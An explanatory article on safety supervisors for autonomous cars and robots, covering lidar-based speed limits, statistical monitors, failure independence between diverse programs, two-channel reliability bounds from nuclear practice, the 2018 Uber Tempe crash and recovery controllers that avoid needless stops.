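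Suppose $R$ is the greatest distance at which the detector is certain to find an obstacle of a given height. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a stopping distance $D$. Solving the braking rule for the speed, with a delay $L$ and a deceleration $a$, gives the limit

$$v = -aL + \sqrt{a^2L^2 + 2aD}$$

The published formula appears to have the last $aL$ under the square root, but $aL$ is a speed and the other terms there are squared speeds, so the units don't match. The mistake would change the result here by only 0.07 metres per second.

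In the simulated test, the obstacle is the back of a car, 0.75 metres high. The brakes slow the car at 7.5 metres per second squared, the delay is 0.01 seconds and the margin is 0.1 metres. Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. This corresponds to a detection range of about 21.2 metres and a stopping distance of 21.1:

$$v = -0.075 + \sqrt{0.075^2 + 2 \times 7.5 \times 21.09} \approx 17.71 \text{ m/s}$$

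The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, but it can reliably detect an obstacle of this height only within 20 metres, because farther away the obstacle could fall between the beams. A lidar with more lasers would increase that distance.

Some of the inputs are optimistic. The supervisor's programs took 7.7 milliseconds on average, but their worst times add up to 48 milliseconds rather than 10. These times also exclude waiting for the next scan. In the Waymo test, the researchers accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 centimetres plus 5%, which is 1.16 metres at this range, more than ten times the margin. The limit falls as each of these is allowed for in turn:

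| Assumption | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| As published | 17.71 m/s |
| Computing takes 48 ms | 17.43 m/s |
| The next scan may also be 0.1 s away | 16.71 m/s |
| The distance may also be 1.16 m too long | 16.26 m/s |

Even with all three changes the limit is only 8% lower, so the method survives them.

Weather has a larger effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth, or 10 metres, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 1 metre. With those ranges, the published inputs give speed limits of 12.1 and 3.6 metres per second. The car would need a reliable way to measure visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

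The simulated lidar also has coarser horizontal steps than Waymo's. At 21.2 metres, an obstacle must be about 37 centimetres wide to guarantee that a beam hits it. The back of a car is wide enough, but a beam is certain to hit a post 15 centimetres wide only within 8.6 metres.

### The tests on recorded and simulated drives

To test the detector on real data, Bansal and colleagues took 16 clear-weather scenes at random from a set of 202 Waymo recordings:

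| Obstacles | Count |
|---|---|
| Labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Not too close for the lidar | 93,030 |
| On a possible collision course | 7,565 |
| Detected, according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Apparently missed | 163 |

They then inspected the 163 apparent misses by hand and found that none were real. In 153 cases the detector had found the obstacle, but the human-drawn label was too large or in the wrong place. In the other 10, the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

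The 7,565 cases aren't independent, because the same vehicle appears in frame after frame. All 10 split detections, for example, were of one vehicle in consecutive frames. If the cases were independent, zero misses would put the miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. If each scene counted as a single trial, 16 successes out of 16 would only show, at the same confidence, that fewer than about 17% of scenes contain a miss. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two. The researchers also judged their own detector's doubtful cases. Most vehicles and people are much taller than the half-metre bound, so the test shows little about low obstacles.

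The simulation had a car approach a stationary vehicle at eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. Each combination ran ten times in three configurations, which makes 2,400 runs:

- Apollo drives alone.
- The car brakes from the first moment, which is the best possible response.
- Apollo drives with the supervisor, and the researchers delete the obstacle from Apollo's detections.

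At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the supervised car had the same outcomes as the car that braked immediately. Above that limit, it had more collisions but still often stopped in time, partly because the lidar can detect an obstacle before the point where detection becomes certain.

A car can still crash even if its supervisor matches the best response. A car that starts at 15 metres per second, 10 metres from the obstacle, needs 15 metres to stop, so no supervisor could prevent a crash. Such a start is outside the safe set and violates the first condition of the induction proof. Three of the eight starting speeds were below the limit, so 300 runs with deleted detections test the guarantee, all in the same traffic situation.

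In a later experiment with different driving software and a different simulator, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026, *Synergistic Simplex*) hid an obstacle in the car's lane from a learned driving system. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a supervisor and in none of the ten with Perception Simplex.

The guarantee is narrower than the one from the induction proof, because the supervisor intervenes only when the main software fails to detect an obstacle. If Apollo detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the supervisor doesn't brake. Bansal and colleagues argue that hitting the deer may be better than a more serious collision with other vehicles. But a bad planner can still cause a crash with an obstacle that the software has detected.

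### Obstacles that move

The proof covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, this is enough for motorways with separated carriageways, but fully dynamic environments remain an open problem. The paper also assumes no sensor fails, and the original design assumes data always arrive fresh. At the speed limit, a car covers 1.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so an old scan quickly uses up the margin. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information, incomplete coverage and wrong thresholds among the ways monitors fail.

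A supervisor could assume that every obstacle might approach at some maximum speed $V$. The distance $D$ then also has to cover the obstacle's movement, $V(L + v/a)$.

For someone walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, the limit falls from 17.71 to 16.3 metres per second. For an oncoming car at 14 metres per second, it falls to 8.6. A supervisor that can't distinguish a parked car from an oncoming one would have to apply the lower limit to both.

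*Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that lidar geometry alone can't reliably distinguish movable obstacles from fixed structures of a similar shape, or a person from nearby objects. To distinguish them, the robot in that study also uses a camera and image recognition, the kind of software a supervisor was supposed to avoid.

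Measuring an obstacle's motion directly avoids the need to classify it. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a construction-site forklift that groups lidar points into generic objects, tracks them, and stops if an object's predicted path comes too close. *ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026) represents each obstacle as a tube through space and time that contains every position consistent with the errors in its measured position and velocity. Checking whole tubes also catches collisions that would fall between checks at separate moments. When obstacles didn't move as predicted, the *ColNav* robot always reached its goal, while the best competing method did so 65% of the time. Even if the geometry is exact, the tube contains the real obstacle only if the errors stay within their bounds. A verified supervisor for moving obstacles would need a proof of those bounds, comparable to the one for detecting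 stationary obstacles.

### Certified safety scanners

Factories already use laser scanners certified to protect people. SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) lists its safety laser scanners at Performance Level d, which corresponds to one dangerous failure every one to ten million hours.

This is a failure rate for the device, not the chance that it misses a person. According to a product listing on DirectIndustry, one scanner can be set to detect objects as small as 30 millimetres across, provided they reflect at least 1.8% of the light. The scanner could miss a thinner or darker object while working as specified. These limits serve the same purpose as the conditions of the lidar bound.

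The rule for setting up such a scanner also resembles the braking rule. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the required distance for someone approaching a machine as

$$S = K \times T + C + A$$

where $K$ is the approach speed, $T$ the total response time, and $C$ and $A$ are additional distances. A mobile robot must add its own movement. For a slow robot on a flat indoor floor, a certified scanner is probably the most practical way to support the assumption that the supervisor's distance readings are correct.

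Sensing is harder in public places. BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* notes that sensors there may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

### Monitors with statistical guarantees

When nobody can prove a bound on a sensor's error, an engineer can estimate one, and a common method is conformal prediction. The engineer collects, say, 999 measurements with known true distances, sorts the errors by size and takes the 990th smallest as the bound. The next error then has at least a 99% chance of being within the bound, provided it comes from the same conditions as the others.

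*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the region around each detected obstacle until it contains the real obstacle with a chosen probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error bound vary with the robot's state, because a single bound would be needlessly large where perception works well. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) tested a monitor that warns of unsafe manoeuvres. On 500 simulated or recorded trajectories, the monitor's miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit.

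These guarantees apply to one prediction at a time, and a robot may make ten a second, or 36,000 in an hour of driving. If we bound the total risk for that hour by adding up the risks of each prediction, keeping it below 1% requires each prediction to fail with a probability below about one in 3.6 million, which is again too rare to measure in practice. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* similarly proves its bound on the risk over a whole run only for perfect perception.

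Statistical checks can also make the supervised system matter again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a supervisor that tests each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the planner proposes another command after every rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that one of ten unsafe commands gets through is

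$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With 50 attempts it is 92%. Repeated proposals are enough to cause this, even if the planner isn't adversarial. The supervisor can prevent it by calculating the whole set of safe commands before looking at any proposal, and accepting only commands in that set. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting an unsafe command then has the same upper bound for every planner, even an adversarial one. If the set is calculated exactly, all the statistical risk comes from the estimate of the robot's state.

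They also prove a limit that no algorithm can beat. Suppose a robot may drive through an open doorway but must stop at a closed glass door. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the supervisor needlessly stops it at the open doorway, $\bar\alpha$ the chance that it lets the robot drive into the glass, and $\delta$ a measure of how much the sensor readings differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. The supervisor lets the robot through the open doorway with probability $1-\beta$. Its decisions at the glass door can differ from that by at most $\delta$, so

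$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If the lidar beams pass through the glass and a glass door gives the same readings as an open doorway, a supervisor that lets the robot through 99% of open doorways also lets it drive into 99% of glass doors. Adding an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass could raise $\delta$ to 0.98, and both error rates could then be as low as 1%.

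## How independent must the supervisor be, and how much reliability does it add?

Suppose a robot's navigation software fails to avoid one obstacle in a thousand, and its supervisor, whose sensor is also imperfect, fails to stop for one in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives a collision rate of one obstacle in a million, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, so that a failure of the navigation software makes a failure of the supervisor no more likely. If both fail on the same obstacles, the supervisor prevents no collisions and the robot still hits one obstacle in a thousand.

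### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on another million.

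Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 97 times. They failed together on 94 inputs, but if their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 0.03.

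The programmers had made the same mistakes. One way to test whether three points lie on a line is to check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They caution that they studied a single small problem, and that extra versions may be useful even if they add less reliability than the theory predicts.

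AI makes it easy to produce extra versions of a program, but those versions don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language helped little. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half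 the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

### Why hard cases defeat both programs

Two programs can fail together even if their authors never met, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of the obstacles a robot meets are hard to detect, such as thin black posts. Two detectors each miss 10% of the hard obstacles and none of the others, so each misses one obstacle in a thousand overall. Even if their misses among the hard obstacles are independent, the chance that both miss the next obstacle is

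$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

The probability that both detectors miss an obstacle is a hundred times the product of their failure rates, because the first detector misses only hard obstacles. When it misses one, the chance that the second misses it too rises from 0.1% to 10%.

With $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the two failure rates, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = f_A f_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

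where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the chances of failure on each particular input. The covariance is positive if both programs tend to have trouble with the same inputs. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly the whole result. An engineer rarely knows its value, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates such software needs.

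### A bound for a simple second system

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems, either of which can shut down its reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software.

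One of the authors of *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) had worked on assessing this pair in the early 1990s. The paper treats the two systems differently. For the complex system A, it uses the probability $p_A$ of failing on a random demand. For the simple system B, it uses the probability $p_B$ that B has any design fault at all that could make it fail on some demand. Littlewood and Rushby call a system without such faults "perfect", and prove that

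$$P(\text{both fail on a random demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. A perfect B never fails, so both systems can fail only if A fails and B has a fault. The probability that both fail is therefore at most P(A fails and B has a fault).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals P(A fails, given that B has a fault) × $p_B$.
3. Whether B has a fault was settled when B was built. If $p_A$ is known, it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand, so the first factor is simply $p_A$.

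With $p_A$ = 0.001, as required at Sizewell B, and an illustrative $p_B$ of 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The bound holds even for hard cases, because it already allows for a faulty B that fails every time A does. $p_B$ is the probability that B has a fault, not the rate at which B fails. A supervisor that fails on 1% of obstacles certainly has a fault, so its $p_B$ is 1, and the bound is no better than A's own failure rate.

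The bound is also an average, and no single robot would have collisions at that rate. Suppose a robot with these values meets a thousand obstacles a day. There is a 99% chance that its supervisor has no fault, in which case the two systems never fail together. If the supervisor does have a fault, they may fail together as often as the navigation software fails, about once a day. The average is one collision every hundred days, but the chance that this robot ever has a collision is at most 1%, however long it operates.

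### Why a proof helps more than tests

Tests can show that a supervisor rarely fails, but they can seldom show that it never fails. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in a million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier result that, in the worst case, even endless successful tests don't increase confidence that a system never fails, because a tiny failure rate would explain them equally well.

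A proof covers every input, so it is direct evidence for a small $p_B$, and a simple supervisor is much easier to prove correct than a planner or a neural network. Littlewood and Rushby consider a $p_B$ between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a well-verified system. The probability is not zero because the specification may be wrong, the verification tools may have bugs, and the proof may not cover some parts. If a final test reveals a single failure, the developers can no longer claim perfection and have to replace the system.

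The definition of perfection covers the complete system, including its sensors and motors. In Safe-ROS, formal verification covered two of the six steps between the lidar and the wheels. If the robot can't stop within its 5-centimetre threshold, the supervisor has a design fault even though every proof succeeded. The published proofs therefore don't justify a $p_B$ of 0.01 for the supervisor as a whole.

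### Chance in the world and doubt about the numbers

The proof takes $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. Even someone who knew $p_A$ exactly couldn't predict whether A will fail on the next demand, just as someone who knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss. Littlewood and Rushby call this aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the value of $p_A$ is epistemic, and more testing reduces it.

The independence in the third step concerns only chance, so an assessor's doubts about the two numbers can still be linked. For example, if A keeps failing in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and trust B less as well.

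For example, an assessor might think it equally likely that the developers were careful, with $p_A$ = 0.0002 and $p_B$ = 0.002, or careless, with $p_A$ = 0.0018 and $p_B$ = 0.018. The averages are again 0.001 and 0.01. But the average of the products is

$$\frac{0.0002 \times 0.002 + 0.0018 \times 0.018}{2} = 0.0000164$$

which is 64% more than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with such links by setting aside a probability $C$ that some common problem, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both systems fail for certain. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the assessor's estimates in all other cases, the bound becomes

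$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

They suggest $C$ = 0.00001, borrowed from a recommended British limit on claims about common failures in nuclear plants. With the Sizewell B numbers, the total is then about 0.00002. Reducing both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to 0.0001 would shrink their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 0.00001 because of $C$.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's later method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", doesn't require an estimate of how the doubts are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

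Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the demand for perfection. They call a system "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below some very small number $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

$$\varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A p_B$$

Successful tests can support this weaker claim. For a reactor that needs about two emergency shutdowns a year for 50 years, the suggested $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in the plant's lifetime. However, the new term then dominates the bound. With $p_A$ = 0.001 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the bound is 0.00011, eleven times as high as for a possibly perfect system.

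Quasi-perfection is harder to establish for a robot. A robot that meets a thousand obstacles a day places as many demands on its supervisor in two and a half hours as the reactor does in 50 years. To have the same 99% chance of no failure in ten years, the robot's supervisor would have to fail on fewer than about one in 365 million demands, a rate far too low to confirm by testing.

### What a shared sensor does to the bound

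If both systems use the same lidar, a failure of the lidar can defeat them together, however good the supervisor's program is. Let $q$ be the probability of such a shared failure on a random demand. It is part of $p_A$, since it also makes the navigation software fail, so the bound becomes

$$q + (p_A - q)\,p_B$$

The supervisor reduces only the second term. With $p_A$ = 0.001 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the result depends mostly on how many of the navigation software's failures come from the shared parts:

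| Share of failures from shared parts | Bound on collisions | Reduction by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 50 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 9 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | None |

If 10% of the failures come from the lidar, even a perfect supervisor would improve the bound only from one in 9,200 to one in 10,000. The developer would gain much more from a second sensor than from further proofs. Littlewood and Rushby derive a formula of the same form for monitors on aircraft, with failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

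Systems can also depend on each other through the logic that connects them. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands but could not send them because of a fault. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The monitor could detect the problem independently, but its warning depended on the status of the computers it was meant to check.

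### What Safe-ROS shares

In the Safe-ROS prototype, the supervisor and the navigation software share the lidar, the program that flattens its measurements into a scan, and the computer. The supervisor doesn't use the position estimated by `amcl` or the path planned by `move_base`, so it can catch errors in either, but it can't detect an obstacle that is missing from the scan. If the computer freezes, neither system can send a command, and whether the robot stops depends on its motor controller.

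Benjumea and colleagues point out that some independence remains, because the agent runs outside ROS in Java while the navigation software uses Python and C++. The experiment with AI-written programs suggests that using different languages is weak protection against shared faults. A better reason to expect different faults is that the two programs do different jobs. The navigation software finds a route, and the agent compares a distance with a threshold.

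Benjumea and colleagues write that a final version should use independent, diverse and segregated systems, ideally with separate processors and redundant sensors. A second lidar of the same model would help if the first broke down, but both would miss a glass door because their beams would pass through it. Nuclear plants often base their protection systems on different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A robot could combine its lidar with an ultrasonic sensor or a bumper switch.

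### What standards and regulators require

Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, if a system performs both safety functions and ordinary ones, all of its hardware and software counts as safety-related unless the developer shows that a failure of the ordinary functions can't cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. For a robot like the Safe-ROS prototype, this would mean either separating the supervisor well enough to show this or developing the whole navigation software to the safety standard, which the supervisor was supposed to make unnecessary.

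The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, gives its inspectors more specific advice in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). For the most important safety functions, called category A, a plant may need several diverse safety systems. If one of them is computer-based, another should work without a computer. Two computer-based systems may be acceptable as a special case, but each must then meet the full requirements for such systems, and the developer needs an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

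The guide also limits the numbers that developers may claim:

| System | Lowest failure probability a developer should claim |
|---|---|
| One computer-based system without a robust justification | about 3 in 10 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems combined | about 1 in 10 |
| One computer-based safety system with the best current evidence | 1 in 10,000 |

The second row applies when several systems are combined. For three systems that each fail on 3 demands in 10, ONR accepts no figure below about 10% for how often all three fail together, because faults common to their software are hard to find. Multiplying the three probabilities would give only 2.7%. The last limit also applies to a formally verified supervisor, although, according to the guide, future advances in software engineering could justify a lower figure.

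ONR is revising the principles behind this guide and plans to publish the new version by the end of 2026. Its July 2026 consultation document replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" to clearly include programmable logic chips. It also puts more emphasis on matching the depth of a safety demonstration to the risk.

The requirements for an inspection robot are therefore stricter when a collision could do more harm. A light robot that can only dent a barrel needs less evidence than one that could release radioactive material. If preventing collisions were a category A function that called for diverse safety systems, a software supervisor would need a second safety system that doesn't use a computer, such as a bumper switch that cuts the power to the motors.

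## What does supervision cost, and what if stopping is not safe?

Adding a supervisor makes collisions rarer, but it can also stop the robot needlessly, and settings that reduce missed hazards usually increase needless stops. A speck of dust can halt the robot if the supervisor brakes on a single lidar point. Waiting for three scans to agree delays braking by 0.2 seconds at ten scans a second, during which a robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 60 centimetres.

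### Why a guarantee makes a supervisor cautious

A proof has to hold in the worst case, so the supervisor always acts as if it were in the worst case. The rover in the earlier braking example has a top speed of 3 metres per second, and its supervisor brakes at 2.85 metres because the proof relies on a deceleration of only 2 metres per second squared. On a clean, dry floor the brakes might achieve 4, and 1.73 metres would be enough. The supervisor can't detect what floor the rover is on, so it brakes at 2.85 metres there too.

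Suppose the rover's planner always avoids obstacles by itself. It starts to turn or brake somewhere between 3 and 5 metres away, with every distance in that range equally likely. An engineer who worries about sensor errors now adds a margin to the supervisor's braking distance:

| Added margin | Supervisor brakes at | Approaches it interrupts at 3 m/s | Highest speed without needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
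| None | 2.85 m | 0% | 3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 3.05 m | 2.5% | 2.97 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 3.35 m | 17.5% | 2.79 m/s |
| 1 m | 3.85 m | 42.5% | 2.46 m/s |

With a one-metre margin, the engineer can either accept needless stops in more than 40% of approaches or slow the rover down, which makes straight stretches take 22% longer.

On a road, needless braking can cause a crash. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled software that could make its vehicles brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), lists 1,194 vehicles. Smart Cities Dive reported that the regulator's investigation had included data on 7,632 hard-braking events.

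### Uber's crash in Tempe

Fear of false alarms can lead developers to weaken a safety function. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority.

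Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second at this point before any emergency braking, because a false alarm could otherwise trigger an extreme manoeuvre. The human operator was supposed to take over, but she was looking down until about a second before the crash. After the one-second wait, braking within the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if this could prevent a collision, so it planned only a gradual slowdown.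 The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the limit from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 28 kilometres per hour, if the brakes had reached full force at once. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, assuming ideal sensors, with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

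The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed on a priority rule with Volvo and left Volvo's braking on. Uber also removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour, so the result doesn't show what would have happened at the speed of the Tempe crash.

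### Giving the supervisor more information

Perception Simplex, the lidar-based supervisor for cars, brakes needlessly because it treats every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's lane. Its only response is a full stop. In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal and colleagues try to reduce needless braking by letting the supervisor and the learned driving software exchange information.

When the driving software proposes an unsafe action, the new supervisor sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests another plan instead of braking immediately. It checks that plan too, and brakes if the plan fails. The final action is safe as long as the check never accepts an unsafe one. If the check sometimes accepts unsafe actions, each extra proposal adds to the risk, as in Wan and colleagues' example.

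The supervisor also receives the driving software's estimates of the lane positions. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

Certification standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs, since a fault in them could spread to the supervisor. Bansal and colleagues therefore draw a graph with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Faults can travel only along the arrows, and the graph has no loops. Whether the supervisor may use an output depends on its relation to obstacle detection, the function that the supervisor backs up:

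| Relation to obstacle detection | Example | May the supervisor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows in either direction | Lane detection | Yes | A fault in obstacle detection alone can't reach it |
| Obstacle detection depends on it | Preparing the sensor data | No | One fault could defeat both the obstacle detector and the supervisor |
| It depends on obstacle detection | Path planning | Not covered | The connection would create a loop, which the analysis can't handle |

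The theorem for lane detection says that if the lanes are correct and obstacle detection fails, the probability that this failure makes the car act unsafely is still zero. The result changes if both fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that wrong lanes lead to an unsafe action directly, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the supervisor. The probability of an unsafe action is then:

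| Design | Formula | With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ | 56% |

The values in the last column are only illustrative. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but under their formula it could be large if wrong lanes often mislead the supervisor.

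### Does assuming correct lanes weaken the guarantee?

Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection doesn't undermine Perception Simplex's safety guarantee. The guarantee holds only when obstacle detection is the sole fault, and it already assumes that other parts, such as the brakes, work. Safe driving requires correct lane positions anyway, because a car with wrong ones might drift into oncoming traffic whatever its supervisor does. They add that lane detection is a comparatively mature technology.

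The claim is formally correct, because the guarantee still covers the same case, but in practice the new design protects the car in fewer situations. Suppose the driving software misses a parked van and also places the lane boundary a metre too far to one side. Perception Simplex would brake for the van, but the new supervisor may place the van in the next lane and only release the throttle.

The comparison with brakes is also weak. Engineers can write down what brakes must do and measure whether they do it, but lane detection is hard to specify, which is the same problem that made a supervisor necessary. A missing arrow in the graph also doesn't make two failures statistically independent. In the main experiment, one learned model estimated both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and lidar, and low sun could degrade both estimates. If the two estimates share an early processing stage,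 a fault there can reach the supervisor through the lane positions, even if the supervisor doesn't use that stage directly, as the theorems require.

A developer could recover some protection by treating any obstacle within, say, a metre of the car's lane as inside it, but this would bring back some of the needless stops. As in Perception Simplex, the guarantee also applies only to stationary obstacles.

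### Results in two simulators

To measure needless braking, Bansal and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA. They placed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's own, and made the driving software miss it. The car could pass safely without braking:

| Design | Collisions | Routes finished | Mean time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
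| With Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information added | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

If both supervisors were equally likely to let the car finish, a difference this large would occur only about one time in 50. Each run ended when the car first came to a full stop, so an unfinished route means that the car stopped needlessly, though it might have been able to drive on afterwards. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both Perception Simplex and the supervisor with lane information prevented every collision, but the car never finished the route with either.

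All these runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and the researchers assumed the lane information was correct. The experiment shows that this information reduces needless stops, but not what happens when it is wrong.

The driving software in CARLA can't accept constraints from a supervisor, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its lane, the car finished 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the supervisor's braking zone. The researchers have not yet tested both exchanges in one vehicle.

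### When the robot can't simply stop

A needless stop is only a nuisance for the rover, but for some other machines, including aircraft, stopping is dangerous even when the hazard is real. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. An inspection robot that normally passes a radiation source in ten seconds receives 3,600 times its usual dose from that source if it stops beside it for ten hours. The radiation may damage the robot's electronics, and someone may have to go in to fetch it, which the robot was sent to avoid.

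Under Arizona's rules for driverless cars, as quoted by the NTSB, a car whose driving system fails must reach a "reasonably safe state", and a complete stop is only one example.

A fallback action that keeps the robot moving is harder to verify than braking. The proof must show that the robot avoids the hazard throughout the manoeuvre and eventually reaches a state where it can remain safe. If the supervisor can choose among several fallback actions, the proof must also cover switching between them.

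### Several recovery controllers on one robot

In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues tested such a design on a wheeled robot that has to stay within one metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. Its fallback controllers steer it back to the path instead of stopping it. For each controller, they computed in advance the combinations of sideways distance and heading from which the robot is certain to recover, meaning that it never leaves the one-metre limit and reaches a small region around the path where the controller can hold it. The computation took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

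While the robot drives, the supervisor predicts where the unverified controller's command will take it. The supervisor passes the command only if at least one recovery controller could bring the robot back from there. It considers only the bends ahead, so it is less cautious than a supervisor that allows for every possible bend.

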